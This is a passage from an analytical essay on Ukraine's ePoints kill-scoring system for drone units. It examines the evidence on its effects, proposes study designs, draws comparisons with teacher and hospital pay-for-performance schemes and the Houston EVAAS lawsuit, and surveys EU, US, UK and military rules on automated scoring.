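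It is also hard to tell how much of the desensitisation comes from the points and how much from fighting through screens. The Conversation's *Prince Harry says his military kills were like chess pieces* discusses the prince's account of killing 25 Taliban fighters in Afghanistan. He had come to see the enemy as chess pieces even though no marketplace rewarded the kills. Bird and Lukomski likewise regard some desensitisation as an almost inevitable result of remote warfare, and suggest that having to review and justify each strike may restore some sense of responsibility. That seems doubtful if the review means choosing the clip most likely to earn points.

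Joe Murphy, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, rejects the comparison with games more firmly. In an article in *International Politics*, he argues that ePoints is best understood as an innovation in procurement and logistics, which Ukraine needed in a war that uses up equipment very quickly. He sees the scheme as a response to digital warfare rather than a cause of it, and says critics have borrowed their language from debates about American drone strikes in a very different kind of conflict. He accepts that the scheme raises moral, psychological and legal questions.

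Murphy is right that a unit with no drones left has a more urgent reason to want points than someone playing for a high score. But units could order directly from manufacturers without being scored, so faster procurement does not explain why the state awards points for killing. The points add an incentive, as Fedorov, who lost his post as defence minister in July 2026, acknowledged when he told Shuster that he wanted "to gamify" the war.

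Pavlo Yelizarov, who commands the drone unit Lasar's Group, objected on more practical grounds that a professional army should be able to judge its own strikes and decide who gets more drones without a game designed by civilians. He also warned that public rankings show Russia which units to attack first. His unit at first refused to take part, then joined at the end of 2024 and regularly ranked among the leaders. He concedes that the scheme has made Ukraine's drone warfare more efficient. A commander who stays out on principle leaves his crews with fewer drones than neighbouring units, so his decision to join doesn't show that the objections were wrong.

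A few of Fedorov's allies have imagined going much further. In what he called a thought experiment, one drone developer suggested to Shuster that pilots anywhere in the world could fly missions without knowing whether they were seeing a simulation or a real battle, like the children in the novel *Ender's Game*. Such a pilot could not take precautions for civilians he believed to be imaginary, or recognise that a man with his hands up was really surrendering. Ukrainian crews know that the people on their screens are real, and the law depends on them acting on that knowledge even when it means fewer points.

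## Testing whether the system improved results

Officials credit ePoints with a steep rise in Russian casualties. They reported that participating teams killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, which The Independent describes as double the figure for the previous October. In March 2026 the count passed 35,300 killed or seriously wounded. Fedorov, then defence minister, said that the higher points for soldiers had "paid off", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026). A year earlier, he said that raising the value of an infantryman from 2 points to 6 had doubled kills within a month, according to a Politico report reposted in Low's *Points For Kills* (2025).

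Even if these counts are all accurate, the points may not have caused the increase. The total depends on how many crews take part, how often each flies, how often a flight hits somebody, and how often the crew films the hit well enough for an analyst to accept it. If each of these rose by 19%, the total would double. Higher points could raise all four, but so could a bigger drone budget or a change in Russian tactics.

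Better filming can raise a unit's score without any extra hits. Suppose a unit hits 100 soldiers a month and submits acceptable video of 60. If the reward doubles and the unit takes more trouble over its footage, it might submit acceptable video of 80 while still hitting 100. Its score for soldiers would then rise by a third, even before counting the higher value per soldier. A unit can also raise its score by neglecting work that earns nothing, and the casualty count would not show that loss.

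### What else changed in Ukraine

The table shows the official counts of Russian soldiers hit by drones, next to Ukrainian estimates of Russian losses from all causes.

| Month | Killed or wounded by drones | Losses from all causes |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 16,262 | 33,220 |
| August 2025 | About 14,800 | 27,940 |
| September 2025 | 18,159 | |
| October 2025 | Nearly 25,000 | |
| December 2025 | 33,019 | |
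| March 2026 | 33,988 | About 32,000 |

The drone counts for July, October and December come from Forces News' *Drone kills*. The March count comes from the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 35,000 confirmed russian losses*, which adds 1,363 hits by artillery. Ukrinform's *Over 66,000 enemy targets in September* gives the September count and says it was 23% higher than August's, which implies the August count. The July and August totals for all causes come from Euromaidan Press' *Russia paid 206 troops for every Ukrainian square kilometer gained in March* (2026). The March total is projected from a daily average in RazomUA's *March could be the bloodiest month for the Russian army in 2026* (2026), which was calculated from the Ukrainian General Staff's figures.

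Between July and March the verified count of Russian losses to drones doubled, while the General Staff's estimate of all Russian losses hardly changed. Drones may have killed soldiers whom artillery would have killed before, or units may have filmed more of their hits. In March the drone count was higher than the estimate of all losses, which should include it. Either the General Staff missed some losses or the drone count included some soldiers twice, and the published figures don't show which. Equal losses could still mean a better defence if Russia attacked less in March than in July, so a fair comparison would need the number of attacks.

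It is unclear how many units took part. DroneXL, citing Fedorov's interview with The Guardian, reports that the number of drone units in the competition grew from 95 in August 2025 to 400. If participation had quadrupled in a few weeks, hits should have risen by far more than 23%. Fedorov had also said in spring 2025 that about 90% of drone units had already scored points. The 95 may therefore be only the units that had ordered through the new marketplace by August. The comparison with October 2024 is more clearly flawed, because the programme was then in its third month and still growing.

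The supply of drones also grew. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026) covers less than four months of deliveries through ePoints, which came on top of central supply. DroneXL estimates that Ukraine used about 9,000 drones a day in autumn 2025, or 15 for every Russian casualty. Without the number of drones used per casualty in March, it is unclear whether crews became more effective or just had more drones to fly. The extra drones are partly due to the scheme, but the state could have bought them without scoring anyone.

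The season also helped the drone crews. The Washington Post notes that Russian losses tend to rise in autumn and winter, when soldiers have less natural cover. Most of the increase after the points doubled came between September and December, as the leaves fell. From December to March the drone count rose by only 3%. Either a one-time response to the higher reward or the loss of leaf cover would produce this pattern.

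Russian tactics changed too. Mediazona's *Russian army in 2025* (2025) describes a command that saved its armoured vehicles and sent infantrymen past Ukrainian positions in groups of one to three, under constant attack from drones and artillery. The Kyiv Independent notes that officials doubled the points in response to such groups. This tactic would probably have raised the casualty count even without a higher reward.

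Russian losses can also rise sharply without an announced increase in points. The General Staff's total reached 68,104 in November 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'One regiment a day'* (2026). That was about twice the March total, although officials had announced no further increase in the points value of an infantryman. Rushton (2026), in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*, connects the rise with heavier Russian attacks around peace talks. Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps told him that Russian commanders with fixed deadlines could not call off failing attacks. If the ministry had doubled the points again that October, the November figures would have seemed to show that the scheme was working.

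Asia Times reports that Russia confirmed more intense attacks on its drone crews after a scoring change favoured those targets. This is a better sign that points influence Ukrainian crews, because Russia has no interest in praising ePoints. However, Ukrainian commanders already wanted more of these attacks, and some crews would have flown them on orders alone.

Scores can also shift between units when pilots move. In a Telegraph report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2026), three of the most successful drone units said the points helped them recruit. If good pilots leave weaker units for famous ones, the leading units improve, but the army as a whole may not.

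### Independent evidence

The best evidence from outside Ukraine's own reporting comes from Russian death records. In November 2026 hackers passed journalists a database from Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) counted at least 490,000 registered military deaths by the end of September. Mediazona checked the files against its own list of named dead, the national register of inheritance cases, court rulings and Rosstat's earlier published statistics. Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026) gives a higher toll because it includes missing soldiers. Meduza's *A leak from Russia’s federal statistics agency made it possible to estimate* (2026) reports that other outlets applied different models to the same files and produced estimates starting at 611,000.

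These records support the claim that Russia has suffered enormous losses, but they are less useful for judging the effect of a change in points, because offices register deaths late. Silent Crow's *Rosstat*, a page by one of the hacker groups, estimates that the register contains 26% of deaths after one month, 69% after six and 99% after a year. If 1,000 soldiers died in September 2025 and another 1,000 in March 2026, the register at the end of September 2026 would show about 990 and 690, so deaths would wrongly appear to have fallen by 30%. Registration has also become slower. Fakti.bg's *New Estimate Reveals Scale of Russian Losses* (2026) notes that almost all the uncertainty in Meduza's estimate lies in the last 12 months, which include most of the period after the points doubled.

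An earlier estimate avoids part of this delay by using obituaries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculated that an average of 240 Russian soldiers died each day in 2024 and 390 in 2025, a rise of 63%, but added that actual losses had apparently not grown so fast. The calculation assumes a steady ratio of obituaries to deaths, and Meduza's *Western analysts say Russia is losing 50,000 soldiers a month* (2026) questions estimates that keep applying that ratio. The 2025 average also mostly covers the months before the points doubled in September.

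Death records also have a limit that time won't remove, because they include soldiers killed by shells, mines and rifles as well as by drones. The Straits Times' *Hacked records show 400,000 Russians killed in war on Ukraine* (2026) reports that some certificates in the leak mention drones in a free-text field, so researchers might eventually be able to track the share of deaths from drones month by month. Even a sudden jump in autumn 2025 could be due to the leaves or the Russian tactics rather than the system.

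### Casualties and ground

Ukraine wants to stop the Russian advance, and casualties are a proxy for that. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that officials have a benchmark of more than 200 Russian casualties per square kilometre, at which Fedorov said further advance "becomes impossible". Euromaidan Press puts the ratio at 61 in July 2025 and 206 in March 2026. Total losses were similar in the two months, so nearly all of the increase came from smaller Russian gains, which fell from 537 to about 155 square kilometres.

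Russia's slower gains are an improvement for Ukraine, but they don't show that the points system caused the slowdown, because Ukraine was also counterattacking. Russia still gained ground in March, after the benchmark had been passed. The ratio of casualties to ground gained can also mislead, because it would rise if mud slowed the advance while casualties stayed the same.

Analysts interviewed by The Washington Post disagree mainly about how much the losses limit Russia. Michael Kofman, who thinks that killing infantry alone won't win the war, said Russia could not build up reserves while losing men at that rate. Franz-Stefan Gady thought Russia was probably losing more men than it recruited but would not run out of them, and that the size of its forces was fairly stable. Emil Kastehelmi of Black Bird Group, a Finnish research organisation, thought the trend was moving in Ukraine's favour.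 He added that the official counts combine dead and wounded, and that some of the wounded may return to fight.

### A study that could answer the question

The ministry could learn much more from its own data, because the value of some targets changed on known dates while the value of others stayed the same. A researcher can compare the two groups before and after a change, which economists call a difference-in-differences design.

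| Strikes per week in one sector | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry (points doubled) | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Supply trucks (points unchanged) | 40 | 48 | +20% |

If better weather or more drones would have raised both counts by 20% without the points, infantry strikes would have reached 120. The estimated effect of the points is the remaining 30 strikes.

This estimate is too high if crews switched from chasing trucks to chasing infantry. For example, conditions alone might have raised both counts by 40%, to 140 strikes on infantry and 56 on trucks. If crews then gave up 8 strikes on trucks and gained 10 on infantry, the true effect is 10 but the estimate is 30. The researcher therefore needs at least one comparison that crews cannot influence by switching targets.

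The change of December 2026, which raised the reward for short-range air defence units that hit jet-powered Gerans, comes close to allowing a test of whether the system improved results. Radar can count how many of these Gerans Russia launches, so researchers would know how many were launched as well as how many were shot down. They could compare the share that these units shot down with the share that aircraft shot down. Faster interceptor drones arrived during the same months and would still make the reward's effect harder to isolate, so researchers should also record which units had them.

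Introducing the next change in stages would give more convincing evidence. The ministry could draw lots and let half the army's corps use the new value two months before the rest, so that weather and politics would affect both halves. Suppose 16 corps take part and their results normally vary by about 30% from one to another. The difference between two groups of eight would have a standard error of about 15%, so anything below 30% could easily be luck. If adjusting for each corps' earlier results cut the unexplained variation to 10%, the study could detect an effect of about 10%. Commanders may object to waiting, though nobody will know before the study whether the new table is better.

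To separate the effect of motivation from that of supply, the ministry could also compare units that receive extra drones through points with similar units that receive drones of the same value without using points. Mölling's *Kampfdrohnen per Klick* describes how units can already order through the procurement agency's system with money allotted to them.

The study would need:

- every dated version of the points table, with the date on which units first heard of each change;
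- a log of all flights, including misses and flights that earned nothing;
- the drones and trained pilots that each unit had at the start of each week;
- the number of Russian attacks, the weather and the ground cover in each sector;
- Ukrainian losses, supply vehicles lost and hours spent guarding roads;
- territory held, taken from a map that the units being scored do not draw.

The last two items are most relevant to Deynega's complaint that nobody earns points for holding a town. If strikes rose while the army lost more trucks and ground than in the comparison sectors, the new value would have done harm.

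Some errors would remain. A unit that expects a higher value in September may submit its August videos late, so researchers should date each strike by the footage. Russian troops move between sectors and adapt to new threats, so a change can also affect the comparison group. Officials may widen the definition of a wounded soldier in the same month that they raise the value assigned to one. Rechecking a random sample of old and new videos under one definition would correct for this, but only for attacks that units filmed.

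### Teacher ratings in Washington, DC

Public services have already run studies of this quality. In 2009 the schools of Washington, DC, introduced IMPACT, which scored every teacher between 100 and 400 based on several classroom observations and, for some teachers, their pupils' test gains. Teachers who scored below 250 received a warning and lost their jobs if they failed to improve within a year. Those who scored 350 or more could receive a bonus of up to $25,000, and a second year at that level brought a permanent raise.

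In *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (2015), Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff compared teachers just below each cut-off with teachers just above it. A teacher with 249 points is much like one with 251, so a clear difference in what they do next probably comes from the warning. Among low scorers, the threat of dismissal raised voluntary departures by 11 percentage points, an increase of more than 50%. Those who stayed improved by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average teacher ahead of about 61% of colleagues. The prospect of a permanent raise improved high scorers' performance by 0.24 standard deviations.

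The method gives little evidence about a teacher with 300 points, far from either cut-off. Another limitation is that the outcome was the next IMPACT score, which teachers might have raised by learning to please observers. *Teacher Turnover, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement in DCPS* (2017), a later study by Melinda Adnot, Dee and colleagues, partly addresses this doubt. It found that when low-rated teachers left, their replacements raised pupils' results by 0.21 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.14 in reading.

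### Bonuses for American hospitals

Medicare's best-known test of hospital bonuses had a disappointing result. The Premier demonstration, which Medicare ran with the Premier hospital alliance from 2003, paid hospitals an extra 1% or 2% for patients with certain conditions if they scored near the top on measures of care, such as giving aspirin to heart attack patients. Peter Lindenauer and colleagues found in 2007 that scores improved by 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points more in participating hospitals than in others over two years.

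In *The Long-Term Effect of Premier Pay for Performance on Patient Outcomes* (2012), Ashish Jha and colleagues then compared deaths at 252 participating hospitals with deaths at 3,363 hospitals that only published their quality scores, using the records of more than 6 million patients.

| Patients who died within 30 days | Bonus hospitals | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12.33% | 12.40% |
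| After six years | 11.82% | 11.74% |

Mortality fell at the hospitals in the bonus programme, but it fell slightly more elsewhere, so the fall by itself is not evidence that the bonuses worked. Hospitals had volunteered for the programme rather than being assigned at random, but this was more likely to exaggerate the bonuses' effect than to understate it.

A similar scheme in north-west England seemed to succeed at first. Matt Sutton and colleagues reported in 2012 that mortality for the rewarded conditions fell by 1.3 percentage points more than in the rest of the country during the first 18 months. Søren Rud Kristensen and colleagues followed the same hospitals for longer and found in 2014 that the early advantage did not last, because hospitals elsewhere later improved faster. A test of ePoints that stopped after one good quarter could also show a gain that later disappears.

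### The dispute over readmissions

In October 2012 Medicare began to cut payments to hospitals where too many patients were readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The penalties first covered patients treated for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Rachael Zuckerman and colleagues reported in 2016 that the readmission rate for these conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015, and that the rate for other conditions fell less.

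Part of this success came from a change in record-keeping. At about the same time, a new electronic format let hospitals list more diagnoses for each patient, which made patients look sicker and lowered the adjusted readmission rate even where the same number came back. Christopher Ody and colleagues found in 2019 that this change accounted for 48% of the decline. After they also adjusted for different starting rates, the targeted hospitals had improved no more than comparison groups.

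Some doctors feared that hospitals were turning away patients who needed a bed. Ankur Gupta and colleagues (2018) studied 115,245 patients with heart failure and found that readmissions fell from 20.0% to 18.4% after the penalties began, while deaths within 30 days of discharge rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues (2018) examined about 8 million hospital stays and also found that deaths after discharge rose faster than before for heart failure and pneumonia, but not for heart attacks.

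Rohan Khera and colleagues (2018) replied that deaths after discharge from heart failure had been rising for years and did not jump when the programme was announced or began. Deaths in hospital had meanwhile fallen. If hospitals send dying patients home or to a hospice sooner, the place of death changes but the number of deaths may not. Suppose 4 of 100 patients die in hospital and 8 die after discharge, and these numbers later change to 2 and 10. The death rate among discharged patients rises from 8.3% to 10.2%, although 12 patients die in both cases. Wadhera's results fit this explanation, since deaths within 45 days of admission did not rise significantly above the earlier trend once the penalties began.

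The evidence shows that the first estimates of the penalties' benefit were much too high, but it doesn't establish that the penalties killed patients. Wadhera and colleagues reported in 2019 that more patients were returning to emergency departments or staying under "observation", neither of which counted as a readmission.

### Why some schemes worked

IMPACT applied large rewards and threats to the individuals whose work observers had watched, while Premier paid small bonuses to whole hospitals for steps in treatment that were only loosely connected with survival. In a 2019 Cochrane review of hospital schemes, Tim Mathes and colleagues found at most small effects and considered the evidence weak.

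Strong formal incentives do not guarantee better results. After 2009 most American states introduced tougher teacher evaluations, but Matthew Kraft and Allison Gilmour found in 2017 that most of the 24 states they studied still rated fewer than 1% of teachers unsatisfactory. Joshua Bleiberg and colleagues, in *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (2023), found that the reforms had almost no effect on pupils' results on average. They also found little sign that stricter designs did better, so the success in Washington may have depended on local conditions, such as a good supply of replacement teachers.

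ePoints has IMPACT's strong rewards, but a strike resembles Premier's aspirin, a useful step that may or may not change the final result. It would be unsurprising if higher points changed what crews attacked and had a much smaller effect on how much ground Ukraine held.

It also matters where the reward sends people or equipment. Dallas used performance scores to identify good teachers and paid them extra to work in its weakest schools, where pupils needed them most. Andrew Morgan and colleagues (2023) found that results there rose close to the city's average, then fell after the district removed most of the payments and many of those teachers left. ePoints, by contrast, gives more equipment to the units that scored well, wherever they are fighting.

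## Legal duties and the right to challenge a score

Teachers in Washington, DC, and Houston could lose their jobs over a low score. In 2014 nine Houston teachers and their union sued the school district over the statistical model behind the scores. Their case is a good guide to what a person needs to contest a score, and it shows that a court may say little about whether the score measures the right thing.

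### The Houston teachers' case

From the 2011–12 school year, the district appraised teachers on their classroom practice, professional conduct and pupils' results. Until 2014 the results counted for half of the appraisal. SAS, a private software company, calculated this part with a model called EVAAS, which compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with average progress across Texas.

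According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the software divided each teacher's result by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the result was, and used the resulting score to sort teachers into five categories. Teachers who scored below −2 went into the lowest category. Suppose one teacher's pupils fall 2.98 points short of average progress and another's fall 3.02 points short, both with a standard error of 1.5. The first teacher scores −1.99 and the second −2.01, so only the second is placed in the lowest category, although the 0.04-point difference between their results is not meaningful.

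In 2012 the district made low scores a reason for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged principals partly on whether the district met it. Only 20% to 25% of these teachers left in each of the next few years, far short of the goal. Even so, a principal who questioned a low score was working against the goal and might have hurt his own appraisal.

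SAS treated its code as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could see how it calculated the teachers' scores, as Education Week (2017) reported. The district did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert witness had far more access to the code than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores.

Finding a mistake would not have helped much either. To correct one teacher's score, the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which could have changed everyone else's score. The district told teachers this in its frequently asked questions.

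### What the court decided

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law. A public school teacher's job counts as property for this purpose while the contract lasts. The district asked the court to reject the teachers' claims without a trial. Judge Stephen Smith refused to reject one of them, that the district's procedures were unfair.

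Judge Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. By the time they challenged the dismissals, the samples no longer existed. The laboratory had explained its general methods and the controllers could question its director, but without the samples they could not look for a mistake in their own results. A federal appeals court overturned the dismissals. Houston's teachers had likewise received only a general description of the model and a list of their pupils, which would not reveal a calculation error. Smith thought the teachers' argument was in one respect stronger than the controllers', because drug tests are routine and academics were still arguing about how to measure teaching.

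The district replied that SAS had a right to its trade secrets. The judge agreed, but said this did not entitle a public body to use a secret formula to dismiss people. The judge said that if the dismissal policy conflicted with the trade secrets, the proper remedy was to drop the policy and leave the secrets alone.

The district also said a score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The judge did not believe a hearing officer would freely disregard the number the district used to identify ineffective teachers. An army officer with 300 calculated shares to approve in an afternoon is in a similar position.

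The teachers lost their other claims. They argued that the scores were so biased and unstable that using them was irrational, but the court held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". It also rejected claims that the system was too vague and that it denied teachers equal protection. The judge used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had used the right data and calculated the score correctly by its own method. A teacher who confirmed the calculation would therefore have had no constitutional grounds left to challenge the measure's quality, which is one more reason to settle whether a measure is good enough before a system starts.

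The court decided only that the procedural claim could go to trial. It did not find that the district had broken the law, and the trial never took place. Other courts need not follow the ruling, which concerned jobs rather than bonuses. Judge Smith cited a 2016 Tennessee case in which a court held that teachers had no property interest in performance bonuses they had not received. Someone who loses a bonus to a calculation error may therefore have a much weaker case than someone who loses a job to the same error.

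The two sides settled in October 2017. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) summarises the settlement as an agreement to stop using the system. The union's own account, AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, describes a narrower agreement not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. Under those terms, the district could in principle use value-added scores again if teachers could check them. The district also agreed to pay $237,000 towards legal costs and set up a panel of staff and officials to advise on appraisals. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, and the union's president said that the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

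### What a person needs to contest a score

Judge Smith's reasons suggest four requirements, which apply equally well to a drone unit.

| Requirement | In Houston | For a drone unit |
|---|---|---|
| The data | Teachers saw a list of their pupils but not all the test results behind the score | The video, the analyst's classification and any competing claim |
| The rule | SAS kept it secret | The points table in force on the day of the strike |
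| A way to recalculate | Even the expert witness could not do it | Multiplying confirmed results by their values |
| Someone able to correct the score | The district would not rerun the analysis for one teacher | A person with authority to overrule the analyst |

A points total is much easier to recalculate than an EVAAS score, because a unit can add it up by hand. Most disputes, however, will be about what a video shows, which arithmetic cannot settle. A unit whose claim is rejected therefore needs to know the reason. "Second video missing" and "target already destroyed" call for different evidence in reply, and without a reason the unit cannot tell what evidence to send.

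An allocation rule that divides a fixed budget can have Houston's other problem, that correcting one result changes everyone else's. If the mine-clearing army finds in April that its inspector wrongly rejected a kilometre in March, the company is owed about 7,300 euros that the other companies have already spent. The command could avoid recalculating everyone's share by holding back 1% of the 2 million euros, or 20,000 euros, which would cover two such mistakes.

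The speed of an appeal also matters. The minimum standards that federal courts in Texas apply to teacher dismissals include a hearing "within a reasonable time", before people who have some expertise and appear impartial. A teacher who wins after a year can still receive back pay, but winning an appeal in June does much less for a unit that needed drones to hold a position in March.

### The European Union

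The EU's AI Act sets duties according to how AI is used. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that informs promotions and dismissals, assigns tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or evaluates workers' performance. It also includes software that helps public authorities decide who may receive essential benefits and services, including healthcare. Developers will have to test and document these systems. Employers will have to tell workers about them, keep the systems' logs and appoint trained people to oversee them.

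These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public hospital that began rating its nurses with AI in 2026 could therefore wait almost four years to comply if it made no significant changes to the system's design.

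The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The 2026 regulation did not postpone the part of the Act containing this right, but it postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The right depends on those rules, so it is doubtful that anyone can use it before December 2027.

All of this applies only to an "AI system", which the Act defines as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only follows fixed rules written by people, and give ordinary spreadsheets as an example. A table that awards 40 points for a tank is therefore almost certainly outside the definition, but the same programme can also use image-recognition software to check the video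 of the tank, and that software is covered because it learned from labelled pictures.

The boundary between these two cases is hard to find. The guidelines count some expert systems as AI, even though people wrote their rules too, because the software reasons from knowledge that experts encoded. A program that applied 200 rules to decide how much credit a damaged tank deserves could be classified either way. The guidelines also exclude some uses of established methods such as linear regression, and treat many years of use as a sign that a method is only "basic data processing". American schools had used models like Houston's since the 1990s, so a European employer could argue that such a model isn't AI. The argument might fail, because the Houston model rated individual people and the guidelines' examples are mostly things like weather simulations and sales forecasts.

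Lawyers writing in Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic behind the Commission's examples and thought it had magnified the Act's contradictions about human-written rules. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the guidelines did not serve their purpose. Both were commenting on the February 2025 version, but the text the Commission adopted in July still counts expert systems as AI systems and excludes fixed rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Until it does, an employer who wants to avoid the Act has a reason to prefer a crude fixed formula to a better statistical one.

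Data-protection law offers more to people scored by a simple formula, because it covers personal data whether or not the software is AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made solely by software that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A law that permits such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

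The Court of Justice has interpreted these rights broadly. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it to grant or refuse a loan. An employer's decision might therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a manager signs what the software proposes. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. Such a rule could have helped Houston's teachers, whose court could only tell the district to stop using the scores. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so anyone designing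 a system should check which text applies.

### The United States

The main federal rules are in the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo M-25-21. The memo defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to employment. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact if it helps decide federal employees' pay, promotion or dismissal, or if it is used for "performance management". They must presume the same of AI used to forecast crime or to allocate care in public health insurance.

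For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before using it, even if the supplier will not reveal the code;
- assess its likely effects, and have someone in the agency who did not help develop it review that assessment;
- monitor the results and train the people who act on them;
- give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

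Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. But small pilot programmes are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

The memo requires federal agencies to test a secret system from outside, by feeding it data and studying its outputs. Such tests would have exposed some kinds of error in Houston's scores, but the memo does not bind school districts. It also excludes software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", so it would not cover a points table for federal workers, which the EU's guidelines would also exclude. Its definition of AI is otherwise similar to the EU's, but adds that no system is too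 simple to count. The memo could therefore cover a regression model that the European guidelines might exclude.

### The United Kingdom

Britain relies more on disclosure. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments, and many of the public bodies attached to them, to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The record describes what the tool does, which data it uses, which decisions people still make and how somebody can appeal. The standard creates no new right of appeal, and departments can withhold information for reasons such as national security. It helps most with the first two requirements in the table, because people can learn from the records that a score exists and roughly what goes into it.

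Since February 2026, Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make most significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Britain had previously kept the EU's approach, which forbids such decisions with listed exceptions. Organisations must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. These rules apply unless a human had "meaningful" involvement in the decision.

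The change makes it easier for an employer to start using an automated score and leaves the worker with nearly the same means of challenging it afterwards. Much will depend on how "meaningful" is interpreted. A review by a manager who has two minutes per case and no access to the underlying data can hardly count as meaningful.

### The military gap

Armed forces are largely outside these rules. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them, and Ukraine is not an EU member in any case. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, which states outside Europe may also join, excludes matters of national defence.

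The American memo excludes AI that is part of a "national security system". An earlier version, OMB (2024), made the same exclusion and noted that the president had reserved those systems for separate rules. The White House issued those rules that October in its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which covered AI that affects federal personnel and required military AI to operate within a responsible human chain of command. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the framework in January 2025, and it is unclear how much of the framework still applies.

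An American copy of ePoints would probably count as a national security system. The legal definition includes systems involved in the command and control of forces, but exempts some routine logistics or personnel management software. The online shop alone might be exempt, but the claims would arrive through the system that directs the fighting, and the points table would be classified.

The table sets out how far the main rules would reach a scheme of this kind.

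| Rules | A fixed points table | Rewards to a whole unit | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Almost certainly not covered | Not covered by the employment duties, which concern individual workers | Not covered if the use is exclusively military |
| EU data-protection law | Covered if it uses personal data | Not covered | Mostly not covered |
| US memo M-25-21 | Not covered | Possibly covered | National security systems not covered |
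| UK data-protection law | Covered if it uses personal data | Not covered | Covered, with exemptions for defence |
| Council of Europe convention | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | National defence not covered |

Even without any military exclusion, a brigade could not use the GDPR to contest its points, because the GDPR gives rights only to individuals. The American memo is the partial exception to this limit, since its definition of high-impact AI mentions an "entity's access to critical government resources".

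Some military law still applies, though it was written for other problems. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of war crimes their subordinates commit if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Scoring data could help prove what a commander knew. If one crew's claims repeatedly show strikes on men who are already lying still, a commander who reads those claims has been warned. The doctrine covers officials who set the points only if they also have effective control over the troops, which an official in a digital ministry is unlikely to have.

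The First Additional Protocol also requires its members to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. This duty covers the drones in Brave1 Market and any software that selects targets. It would stretch the usual meaning of "method of warfare" to include a table that changes which targets crews choose, and a ministry could easily reject that argument.

Defence ministries also have their own AI policies. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 deals with autonomy in weapons, and a British directive of 2024, JSP 936, covers AI throughout defence, including uses that do not involve weapons. Either could apply to software that checked strike videos or fired a drone. A points table contains no AI and is not a weapon, so it could influence thousands of attacks without falling under either policy. The rules of armed conflict still govern each attack, but no rule described here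 requires anyone to assess the incentive the table creates before it takes effect.

### When points affect one soldier

The legal position changes if points decide something about an individual, as they would under the military ombudsman's proposal to discharge soldiers who collect 12 points. If a clerk mistakenly records a month with combat orders as a month without them, the soldier receives 0.4 points instead of 1. If he is later posted to the rear, where a month earns 0.2 points, he will need three more months to make up the missing 0.6.

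Ukraine's 2010 data-protection law gives people the right to know how automatic processing of their data works and the right to be protected from automated decisions with legal consequences. The state can restrict these rights for national security, so a soldier might not be able to rely on them. The discharge scheme should therefore have its own appeal procedure. This procedure would be simpler than most, because every soldier could compare a monthly statement with his own record of where he served and under whose orders.

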